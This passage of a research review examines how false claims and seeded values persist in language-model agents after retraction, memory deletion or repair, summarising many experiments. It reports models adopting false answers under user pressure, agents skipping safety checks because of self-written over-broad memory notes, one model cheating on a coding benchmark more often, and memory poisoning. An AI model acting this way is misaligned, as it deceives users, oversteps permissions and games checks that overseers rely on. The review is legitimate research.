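| Gemma-2-2B | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 0.31 |

On TruthfulQA, four of the models came close to their baseline. On MMLU-Pro, every model kept more of the shift. The models answered only 27% to 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly without pressure, so they may have had fewer correct answers to return to. But low accuracy doesn't explain all of the remaining shift. After the pressure and the reset, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly in a clean conversation.

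Shnaidman then compared eight ways of repairing the conversation.

| Operation | What the model reads before it answers | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The full history and a request to ignore it | 2 |
| User retraction | The full history and "I was wrong earlier" | 2 |
| System reset | The full history, with a warning in the system prompt | 2 |
| Self-verification | The full history and an instruction to check the facts | 3 |
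| Neutral summary | A note that no user claim counts as verified | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, with user claims marked as excluded | 12 |
| Truncation | The question and a reset request | 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |

A pair counted as restored only if its averages met five conditions. The probability of the wrong answer had to be within 2.5 percentage points of its clean value. Accuracy could be at most 1 point below its clean value, and the probability of the correct answer at most 2.5 points below. The last two conditions limited how much more evenly the model could spread its probability over the options, so that it couldn't pass by becoming undecided. The low counts don't depend much on these thresholds. A looser rule raised the first three counts from 2 to 3 and left the rest unchanged.

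Deletion could not have failed, because it gives the model exactly the same prompt as the clean conversation. The more informative comparison is between the repairs that kept the history and the two that replaced it with text that never names the wrong answer. This comparison suggests that the experimenters would do better to rewrite the release agent's notes without the claim than to add a warning to them. The test of self-verification was limited, however, because the models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't write out any checking.

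Removing only some of the three pressuring messages left most of the effect in place. In five pairs with large residues, the wrong answer was on average 46 points more probable than in a clean conversation. The gap was 41 points without the most forceful message and 28 with only the mild "I think the answer might be". It fell to zero when Shnaidman removed all three messages.

Several controls narrow down the cause:

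- A neutral conversation of the same length left a gap of −0.7 points, compared with 30.3 for pressure across all fourteen pairs, so length alone doesn't explain the residue.
- When the user pressed the correct answer instead, the models gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset and gave the usual wrong answer only 0.053. Repeated insistence therefore doesn't make models wrong in general. They seem to keep leaning towards whatever the user advocated.
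- When Shnaidman shuffled the option letters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, it chose the old letter no more often than chance but still chose the old answer in 55% to 60% of cases. The residue followed the content of the answer.

### Adding evidence for the opposite

In another condition, Shnaidman kept the whole history and added a block of "trusted evidence" for the correct answer. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset, and the model chose the user's wrong answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. So a model can answer correctly even when it can still read a false claim.

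The models overshot baseline, though. The wrong answer became 5.5 points less probable than in a clean conversation, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro reached 90%, far above their accuracy without pressure. The evidence they received was built from the benchmark's own answers. The release agent's experimenters have no answer key for how much risk a deadline justifies, so they would have to rely on ordinary evidence such as the survey.

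How far ordinary new evidence moves a model depends on how much weight the model gives to the evidence it already has. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with coin tosses in nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model some past tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses. From how far the model's estimate moved, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. A list of 64 tosses should be worth 64, but it was worth 20 to 53, depending on the model. A summary of the same 64 was worth 9 to 151, and larger models were no more accurate.

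Suppose the release agent's notes say that 48 of 64 quick releases kept their customers, but only 4 of the next 16 do. Someone who started with no opinion and counted every release equally would now estimate the rate at about 65%. By the same calculation, an agent that gave the notes the weight of 9 releases would estimate 44%, and one that gave them the weight of 151 would estimate 70%. The same new results could therefore reverse one agent's belief that quick releases usually keep customers while barely changing another's.

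It helped to have a reasoning step write the counts into the context first. The models then weighted 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 67, in either form. But they also followed the written count when it was wrong, so a false figure in an agent's notes would influence it just as much as a correct one.

### Why a correction doesn't erase what it corrects

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute an internal representation of each token as they read it. Later tokens can draw on these representations through a process called attention but can't change them. By the time the model reaches a correction, it has already processed the false statement as if it were true.

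Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested an implication of this using 200 short texts. In one, the model read that a meeting was on Thursday, then read a correction moving it to Monday, and then had to complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control text, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner instead. Both texts therefore contained the word "Thursday", but only the first had ever given it as the day of the meeting.

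Ding measured the difference in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds between two answers by e, or about 2.7. In eight of nine models, the corrected value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with the control, which makes its odds about 1.8 to 10 times higher. The models may still have given the right day. If the odds of Thursday against Monday had been 1 to 1,000, a tenfold increase would only make them 1 to 100. But if the release agent were evenly split between approving and delaying a release, the same increase would raise the probability of approval from 50% to 91%.

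To find how the old statement affected the answer, Ding blocked attention, preventing chosen tokens from drawing on chosen earlier ones. In six models, the effect remained when the answer couldn't draw directly on the old statement, but disappeared when no later token could, including those in the correction. These models had read the correction, "Monday", with "Thursday" already in context, so their representation of the correction carried a trace of the old value. In the other three models, including the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, at least half of the effect came directly from the old statement.

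Most of Ding's study concerns sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer initially seems to be what the man hunted. After reading such sentences, models were more likely to favour the structure of that first reading in later text. Ding then replaced the models' representations of "the deer" with ones computed under the correct reading, and the effect almost vanished in the two largest models tested this way. This is further evidence that a model processing later text can draw on an interpretation it formed before reading the correction.

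Seven of the nine models in the correction test were base models, without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Of the two that had it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shifted 1.8 nats towards the corrected value, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted 2.2 nats away from it. The base version of the Qwen model had shifted 1.4 nats towards the corrected value, so further training may be able to reverse the effect, but it doesn't do so reliably.

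### Models rarely withdraw their own answers

Shnaidman's conversations also contained the wrong answers that the models had given under pressure. Some of the residue may come from models staying consistent with their own replies, and the design can't separate that effect from the user's influence. The same confound applies to the release agent, because it wrote the summary and the checklist itself.

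*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied when a model takes back an answer without being asked. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and collected wrong answers that conflicted with what the same model said when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give her correct birthplace when asked where she was born. When allowed to continue writing after their answers, the models withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of these errors, depending on the model and the questions. When a model did withdraw an answer, that answer was wrong 77% to 99% of the time.

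To explain the low rates, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones on other questions. On the new answers, its score predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. As the models gave wrong answers, their activity often resembled their activity for correct ones, even though they had the knowledge to reject those answers. Pushing the activity towards "wrong" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all their answers, and pushing it the other way made them withdraw almost none.

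An agent might therefore agree, when asked, that open warnings matter more than the shipping date, but still follow its checklist without comment. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those often correct themselves, but written reasoning doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), users supplied false equations along with mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on problems it could otherwise solve fell from 98.0% to 85.6%. Telling it to correct false information raised this only to 88.2%, while training it to make the correction in its first step of reasoning raised it to 95.7%. Early correction matters because later steps can build on an uncorrected error.

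Misleading a model may also be easier than correcting it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models answer a question, read the answers of six simulated colleagues, and answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the colleagues disagreed among themselves and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the colleagues disagreed and 51.5% when all six were right. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 47.3 points, but the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 18.8.

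Part of that difference comes from the experiment's design. Qu et al. point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the colleagues in the experiment gave no reasons for their answers. The comparison condition also favoured the truth, because three of the six colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Going from that split to all six giving the same wrong answer is a bigger change than going to all six giving the right one. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost completely whether the group was right or wrong. The asymmetry may be real, but the headline figures probably exaggerate it.

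### Could some remaining influence be rational?

Text in a model's context does not always push it towards the false claim, even if a retracted record always leaves some trace in the output. Shnaidman's neutral conversations were as long as the others and left the probability of the wrong answer almost unchanged.

A better objection is that a retracted claim can still be evidence. Whoever wrote the retraction might be mistaken or trying to hide an inconvenient fact. If the release agent trusted the false record and doubted the note, it would be careful to keep some of its belief, and a hysteresis ratio a little above 0 would be reasonable.

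That doesn't fit the details of Shnaidman's results. In one control, the wrong answer was labeled "unsupported or incorrect" when it first appeared, and nobody ever argued for it. Its probability still rose by 7.2 points. In another, the claim was quoted with a note that it was not evidence, and the rise was 4.6 points. As in the human studies of correction, mentioning a claim can be enough to make it more influential. For the third of wrong answers least plausible to each model, the average probability rose from about 1 in 10,000 in a clean conversation to 23% after the pressure and reset. It's hard to see how a withdrawn claim could provide enough evidence to justify such a change.

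Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with an exact standard. They told a model that a source had picked a particular answer to a four-choice question, and stated how often the source was right. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. It then names a given answer with probability r if that answer is correct, and (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the natural logarithm of the odds of that answer should change by

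Δ = ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of pure guessing, and negative below that. A source that is right 5% of the time should cut the odds that its answer is correct to about a sixth of what they were.

Two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards a source's answer on average even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 nats to the shift, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved about 0.44 nats towards an answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

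The same models did respond to a direct denial. When a professor said that the answer was not a particular option, its odds fell by 3.1 nats in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models seem to respond much better to being told that a claim is false than to information that makes its source worthless. A note telling the release agent that quick releases do not keep customers might therefore work better than one telling it that the data were invented. But that is a different claim, and the experimenters may have no evidence for it. Denial also doesn't always work. In Shnaidman's test, labelling an answer as incorrect made it more probable, though those models were older and couldn't reason before answering, and the label came in an earlier message.

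### Newer models recover more often

Some newer open models do much better. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A user pressed a false answer until the model adopted it, and the researchers then repeated the question with the conversation still in place. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 8% of 300 such cases, compared with 93% of 199 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 90% of 159 for Qwen 3.5 9B.

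Dutta and colleagues also tested six models from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 families, with 20 to 120 billion weights. These models adopted the false answer in 87 cases. They gave the right answer in 79 of those cases with the conversation history in place and in 75 without it, so removing the history brought no benefit. When the researchers reworded the question and asked it after five unrelated exchanges, only 57 answers were right. Testing only the original question may therefore overstate how well a model has recovered.

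The measured effect of the pressure in this study also depends on the control. In a closer comparison of 46 cases, Llama 3.2 3B was right 16 times with the full history and 42 times with a neutral one. When the researchers removed only the pressure and kept the model's original correct answer, it was right 23 times. The final prompt told it to disregard "any prior claims", and it may have disregarded its own correct answer too. The pressure seems to have reduced the number of correct answers by 26 compared with the neutral history, but it reduced the number by only 7 compared with the same conversation without the pressure.

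A model can fail to recover even if it no longer accepts the false claim. Of the 126 answers that five models gave with the full history, 68 were correct and only 20 endorsed the false claim. In another 36, the model declined to answer or hedged. The release agent might similarly respond to a retraction by asking for more tests, which could make it more cautious than the never-seeded control.

All of these recovery tests used open models and questions with known answers, and no known study has repeated them on the leading closed models of 2026. The tests were also conversations, so they don't show what happens once a claim is in an agent's notes, where Mao and colleagues found that retraction achieved little. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) gives one example of how recent models handle a withdrawn item, though it concerns privacy rather than belief. A user asked for a schedule to share with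 someone called Sam, added a relative's medical appointment, and then said not to mention it. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both left the appointment out of the schedule. GPT-5.5 told Sam only that it would leave something off, but GLM-5.2 named the appointment in its message to Sam. An agent that did the same could write in its next summary that it is ignoring the claim that quick releases keep customers, which would put the claim back into its notes.

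## Whether values and dispositions reverse as facts do

Most of the recovery tests described so far used questions with known answers. The release agent's preference for speed over caution cannot be checked against a correct answer, and it may return to baseline more or less easily than a false belief does. No known study has seeded a fact and a value in the same agent, removed both and compared what was left.

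A value might persist more than a fact because it can shape many of an agent's notes, while a fact such as a door code affects only a few. The agent also can't check a value against a single true answer. And it can store a value as a rule without the reason for it, so withdrawing the reason leaves the rule in place. But the model's trained tendencies about risk, honesty and harm may take over again once the seeded text is gone.

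### Rules without reasons

The best evidence concerns rules. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a fresh session, with a high-stakes task where it should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

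Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped that step in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. Across five models, 93% of the notes were broader than what the user had said. Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two versions of a note:

m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

Here c₀ is the situation in which the user gave permission. If an agent exactly follows the first note, it acts without asking only in c₀, so its rate of unwarranted actions is zero. If it follows the second note, it acts without asking in every situation, and the rate rises to P(x ≠ c₀), the share of tasks outside c₀.

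One variant closely resembles the release agent's case. The user said only "you should prioritize speed here", and 32 of 575 notes tied this to the current task. Most recorded it as a standing goal. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted too soon in 51% to 57% of the tasks that called for asking the user, and in 72% of the coding tasks where it could have run a check itself.

This study resembles a removal study, although it wasn't designed as one. Some agents had only their note from a conversation, much as the release agent keeps its checklist after the false record is gone, while others had the original transcript. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the rate of unsafe actions was usually 1.1 to 4.3 times as high with the note as with the transcript. If the transcript stands for the source record and the note for what remains after deletion, the hysteresis ratio is above 1. The comparison is loose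 because an agent before deletion would have both texts. A proper control would also need an agent that did the same chores and wrote its own notes, without a user telling it to stop asking.

Losing the reason doesn't explain all of the unsafe behavior. When the task was to apply a batch of already-reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either text, although the transcript clearly showed that the permission was for a small clean-up. Ratings of how broad a note was also didn't reliably predict how often the agent went wrong. An experimenter who reads the release agent's remaining notes may therefore misjudge how much they still influence the agent.

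Newer models don't all respond alike. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes about the repairs. Those notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Fable 5.

### Many notes and no answer key

The idea that a value persists because it shapes many notes has only indirect support. Dabas and colleagues, who tested agents with memories of a user's private habits, varied the share of memories that favoured one side, such as speed. A small share produced nearly the full drift. A value therefore needn't spread far to survive a clean-up, though this doesn't show that values spread into more notes than facts do. If the experimenters remove nine of the release agent's ten speed-favouring notes, the tenth may have almost as much effect as all ten had.

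Rewriting memories could even strengthen what is left after the seeded ones are removed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of how repeated summarising might turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a standard set of moral questions, with and without dark stories in the context. A hundred of the stories came from murder cases, and 200 described everyday deception, violence, breaches of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. The stories lowered average accuracy by 12% to 31%. GPT-4.1 mini dropped from 60% to 49% after the murder stories. The extra errors were concentrated in morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people, while accuracy fell less on questions about plain physical harm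 or dishonesty.

So judgements seem to move more where the right answer is less clear. But the GPT models and DeepSeek V3.2 became more lenient, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B became stricter, sometimes condemning harmless behaviour. A lower score is therefore not evidence of one shared change in values. The study also had no condition with neutral stories of the same length, so some of the loss may have come from reading a lot of unrelated text. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) makes this a serious possibility, because it found that emotional images and stories with no moral bearing on the question shifted models' judgements by over 30%, even in clear-cut cases.

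Yu and colleagues never removed the stories and retested the models. They suggest periodically resetting the context as a defence, but they didn't try it.

Values lack a known correct answer to check against, which matters mainly when some of the seeded text remains. An agent that still sees a false claim about a capital city can reject it using what it learned in training. But if it sees "put the shipping date ahead of open warnings", it has to decide whether this is a mistake or a company policy. If the text is gone, the agent has nothing to check in either case.

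### What training pulls the agent back to

Training can prevent an agent from adopting an assigned value at all. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people values from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. These agents discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and kept a summary of each discussion. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2% to 7% drifted later.

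The low rate of drift is weak evidence about removal, because these agents could still read their assigned values. It is also unclear what default values the models were reverting to. In earlier survey tests, models leaned towards Western, liberal views, but here many moderate profiles moved towards traditional values and a concern with physical and economic security. A model's default may therefore depend on the role it is playing.

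An accident provided a better test of what happens when a description is removed. An always-on agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly began referring to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software, which included Paul's description in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. The earlier conversation, in which the agent had spoken as Paul, was still in the context.

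Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault on purpose. Without the description, and after one or more automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, such as by treating Paul as a third party. None of the 20 sessions with the description on every turn went wrong. Putting the description back at the next message prevented the problem in all ten sessions tested.

When a user objected, 13 of the 37 affected agents went back to chatting normally, but agents that did this usually hadn't recovered. Across two rounds of such tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the other 17 identified themselves as Claude. In comparison, all 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed, but the original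 scheme gave similar counts of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

This supports the idea that training takes over again, since the agent went back to its trained identity even with pages of its own contrary behaviour in view. The context could delay the change, though. When the last exchange before the description disappeared was an in-character conversation as Paul with a person, none of 20 agents visibly slipped. Unlike the story experiments, this study measured behaviour after a removal. But it measured which name the agent answered to, and an agent could change its name without changing how it weighs a deadline against a warning.

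One direct question revealed the gap between Paul's apparent and actual recovery. To check for such a gap in the release agent's preference, the experimenters would need to give the agent new decisions in which speed and caution conflict.

A strong trained tendency gives little protection while a contrary note remains in memory. Sonnet 4.6 almost always checked before acting when it had no memory, but a short note of its own was enough to overturn that tendency.

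Second, the trained default isn't the same as the control. In the earlier example, returning completely to that default would leave the release agent at 70% caution, 10 points below the control.

None of this applies if the value has entered the weights, because training then supports the seeded value instead of opposing it. Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, stored goals in LoRA adapters for two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. The models scored 0.81 to 0.90 on tests of whether they kept to those goals, including after the text was gone.

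### A restored self-description

*Layered Mutability*, by Krti Tallam, reports two experiments and provides the figure that most directly suggests a lasting change in disposition. In the first experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to give concise, decisive answers with few caveats, and let the agent build up memories. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memories.

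The agent gave advice on five work problems, such as whether to release a fix that had passed only a brief test. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
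| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For decisive style, the hysteresis ratio is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. It looks as though restoring the description achieved little.

However, Tallam removed the description and kept the memories, the reverse of removing a seeded memory. The memories also favoured speed independently of the description, since they came from user requests such as "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness". The equivalent for the release agent would be to restore its original instructions but leave the false record in place, and nobody would expect that to bring back its caution.

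The experiment should have included a control agent that served the same users and saved its own memories, but always had the original description. That agent might also have scored 5.4, which would mean the edit had no lasting effect. The edit could have had a lasting effect only by changing which requests the agent saved or how it worded them, and the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

The scoring adds some doubt about the ratio. The edited agent was already at the top of the scale without memories, so the true shift may have been larger than the scale could measure. The second model also saw the current self-description as it scored each answer, which could have affected the scores.

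Tallam's later pilot used memories with no leaning, a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers written in advance. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, three times each. In place of a judge, Tallam used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If d is the distance between an answer and the control's answer to the same task, the ratio is

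d_restored / d_edited with memories

It averaged 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These numbers can't be residue from the edit, because nothing in the restored agent's input depended on it. The input was the original description, the fixed questions and answers, and the task. An agent whose description was never edited would receive the same text if it had the same memories. By the argument for full reversal, the two agents must behave alike apart from sampling and serving noise, so the true residue is zero. The ratio is near 0.79 because the control had no memories, and adding 50 questions and answers to a prompt changes the replies.

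Reply lengths fit this explanation. Claude Haiku's replies averaged 1,726 characters in the control and 1,530 with the edited description alone. After Tallam restored the original description and kept the memories, they averaged 1,143. The stored answers were brief, and the model probably copied their style.

Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting influence from a general effect of added text. The planned follow-up would show what effect the memories have, but memories written in advance can't carry any influence from the edit, so a test for lasting influence would need agents to write their own.

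### Drift in long coding sessions

Another kind of disposition is the reserved manner that training gives a coding assistant. In a new chat, a model may say that it has no favourite programming language, but after hours of coding it may pick Python. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a real coding session of 1,242 turns at up to 12 points and asked 23 models five such questions at each point. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual manner. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

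In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session. The largest of these drops was 1.00, in a model tested at only one point. In a later test of newer models, Opus 5 dropped by 1.20, Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

Replacing the conversation with a summary (compaction) didn't reliably reset the drift. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change was −0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.02. This result comes from Claude Sonnet 5, which had drifted by only about 0.17 according to the main judge. Judges from other model families disagreed about whether it had drifted at all, so there may have been little to reset.

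A reminder of about 78 tokens did clearly raise Sonnet 5's score, from 1.54 to 2.91 in ten of the sessions. The reminder stated that the model was an AI with no aesthetic preferences and included an example of a brief, correctly formatted answer. As placebos, Ding and colleagues tried exchanges of the same structure about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. These raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so a structured interruption alone gave roughly a quarter to nearly half of the benefit.

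On a separate test of strict output formats, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder. The models followed the format in 82.1% of cases with neither, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo. For format, at least, the reminder seems to work as a general reset of style. Its wording mattered more for the questions about preferences, but there it practically contained the answer the judge was checking for.

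The reminder also changed models that hadn't drifted. Opus 4.1 scored 0.93 after the session and 0.88 after filler, but 2.77 with the reminder. That is far above its baseline, so the word "restore" is misleading. A reminder to be careful could similarly make the release agent more cautious than the control without removing any of the influence that had made it hasty.

Ding and colleagues left the session in the context throughout, so they didn't test removal, and willingness to name a favourite language is more a matter of style than of values. But one of their controls is relevant to interpreting any change that remains after memories are removed. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the score about as much as the real one, so the models were responding to the kind of text in front of them more than to the particular history.

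### Changed values or an ordinary response to text

Suppose a well-controlled experiment finds that the release agent chooses caution 9 points less often than the control after the false record is deleted. This could mean that the agent's values have changed, or that it is responding to its leftover notes as a model responds to almost any text.

A 9-point gap is well within the range of ordinary responses to changes in context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), changes to the details of a moral dilemma mostly made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. Tallam's neutral questions and answers changed the replies even though they were unrelated to the tasks.

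The case for a change in values depends on how broadly the shift extends. The notes that Liang and colleagues' agents wrote during coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks. A general response to extra text wouldn't explain such a consistent push towards acting without asking. The agent that avoided a provider after the user had withdrawn the objection also shifted in a consistent direction, but only for one brand.

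With frozen weights, both readings place the influence in the text. Copying all of the release agent's remaining notes and settings to a never-seeded agent on the same model therefore wouldn't distinguish the readings, because the second agent would behave like the first under either one. Telling the release agent to ignore its checklist wouldn't distinguish them either, since models often keep being influenced by text they have been told to disregard.

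To separate the readings, one could test the agent in cases its notes don't cover and compare it with an agent whose notes match in length, format and subject but don't favour speed. If both agents differ from the control by similar amounts and in no consistent direction, the residue is an ordinary response to having more text. If only the seeded agent favours speed, and only for customer releases, it is probably following a local rule. If it also hurries changes to the internal payroll tool, and ranks speed above caution when asked about unfamiliar cases, its values have changed in the sense used here.

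That value would still depend on the notes, unless the agent's experience had also entered its weights.

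## How to restore the agent: tracing descendants, replay and corrective reminders

Suppose the company wants its release agent to behave as if nobody had planted the false record, but to keep what it learned during the week about unreliable tests and the payments team's warnings. Deleting only the record leaves the checklist in place, and wiping the whole memory erases those lessons. Other methods fall between these two.

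| Method | Removes | Keeps | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | The record | Everything derived from it | The agent derived nothing that matters |
| Delete the record and everything derived from it | All stored items it influenced | Unrelated items | A complete list of what came from what |
| Delete only what has no other support | Items that depend on the record alone | Items with another source | The same list, and a sound test of support |
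| Replay | Every later state | Earlier states, and later lessons the agent learns again | A saved state, correct inputs and no lasting outside effects |
| Wipe back to a saved state | Everything learned since | Everything learned before | A saved state |
| Add a correction | Nothing, or only the record | Everything else | The correction exactly offsets the old influence |

Few agents support more than plain deletion. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. No work reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Several other studies from 2026 do measure these.

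### Deleting everything derived from the record

A provenance graph has a node for each stored item and an arrow from each item to whatever the agent produced from it. In the release example, arrows lead from the false record to the summary, and on to the rule, the plan and the checklist. These are the record's descendants, and a system can find them all by following the arrows.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, built a system that first withdraws all the descendants, so that the agent can't use them during the repair, and then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. On two benchmarks, six memory systems without this feature left 70% to 94% of the affected items available. The new system left none available when it had a complete graph, but its design guarantees this result, since it withdraws everything the graph lists.

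Rebuilding was harder. After a deletion, attempting every possible repair restored 24.6% of the candidate items on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other. When the researchers supplied a corrected version of the source, the figures rose to 48.8% and 35.6%, because many items can't be rebuilt without some version of the source. The release agent might also recover more of its notes if the company replaced the invented customer data with real data. But the never-seeded control didn't have the real data, so this would also move the agent away from the control.

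The graph has to be almost complete, because one missing arrow can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the arrows, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they dropped 5%, 61.8% did. The graph also doesn't cover changes that training made to the agent's weights. For skills the agent had learned through training, cleaning the stored items raised a measure of how well the skill suppressed the withdrawn data only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding a method that retrains the weights raised it to 86.4%.

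Tracing a memory's descendants also requires recording which cached results depend on it. In *PLACEMEM*, Ganguly (2026) ran 48 turns with a simulated model and counted 17 uses of outdated cached results after corrections. There were none when corrections also invalidated the cached results that depended on the corrected information.

Even a perfect graph can't separate good content from bad within a single entry. For example, the release agent's summary contains the true statement "Reviewed four releases" next to the claim about customers. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory and finds that deleting by source works best. But it also reports that no automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate record without destroying the record, so its recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

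Deletion also can't bring back what the agent overwrote. Suppose the agent had a rule to hold any release with open warnings and replaced it with the rule about shipping dates. Deleting the new rule leaves the agent with no rule. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tested this by giving an agent a wrong update and later telling it that the update was wrong, without repeating the original value. A memory that kept the old value, with a link showing what had replaced it, restored the value every time, while a version that discarded old values never did. Another system, Graphiti, also never restored the value, because it kept the old value but had no operation for making it current again.

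### Items with independent support

The release agent's checklist might also include the line "rerun the test suite that fails at random". The agent learned this from test results, and the control would have this information too. Deleting the whole checklist because part of it came from the false record would also remove that line.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to avoid such losses. Their method starts with a set F of memories already known to be faulty and follows the arrows to collect A₀, everything those memories may have affected. It then looks at S(v), the evidence that each affected step v cites directly. User requests don't count, because a request prompts a step without supporting its content. The method keeps v if

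there is some p in S(v) such that p ∉ F ∪ A₀

A saved memory counts as supported if at least one trail leads from it back to a trusted source outside the affected set. The system then deletes the faulty memories, sets aside some of the unsupported ones, and reruns the affected steps that influence the final answer.

An item can pass the check even if the surviving source supports only part of it. In the researchers' example, a travel plan that fixes a destination and a budget survives even if a clean source supports only the destination. The release agent's checklist would also survive, because test results support one of its lines.

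Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. They checked whether the repaired agent answered correctly, then loaded its repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. The fourth column below combines the two results, and its values are approximate.

| Repair | Correct after repair (%) | Of these, wrong when asked again (%) | Correct both times (%) | Model calls |
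|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 33 | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 68 | 9.8 |
| Support check, rerun selected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 63 | 5.7 |
| No support check, rerun selected steps | 88.0 | 26.5 | 65 | 6.5 |
| Support check, rerun all steps possible | 84.0 | 7.1 | 78 | 24.0 |

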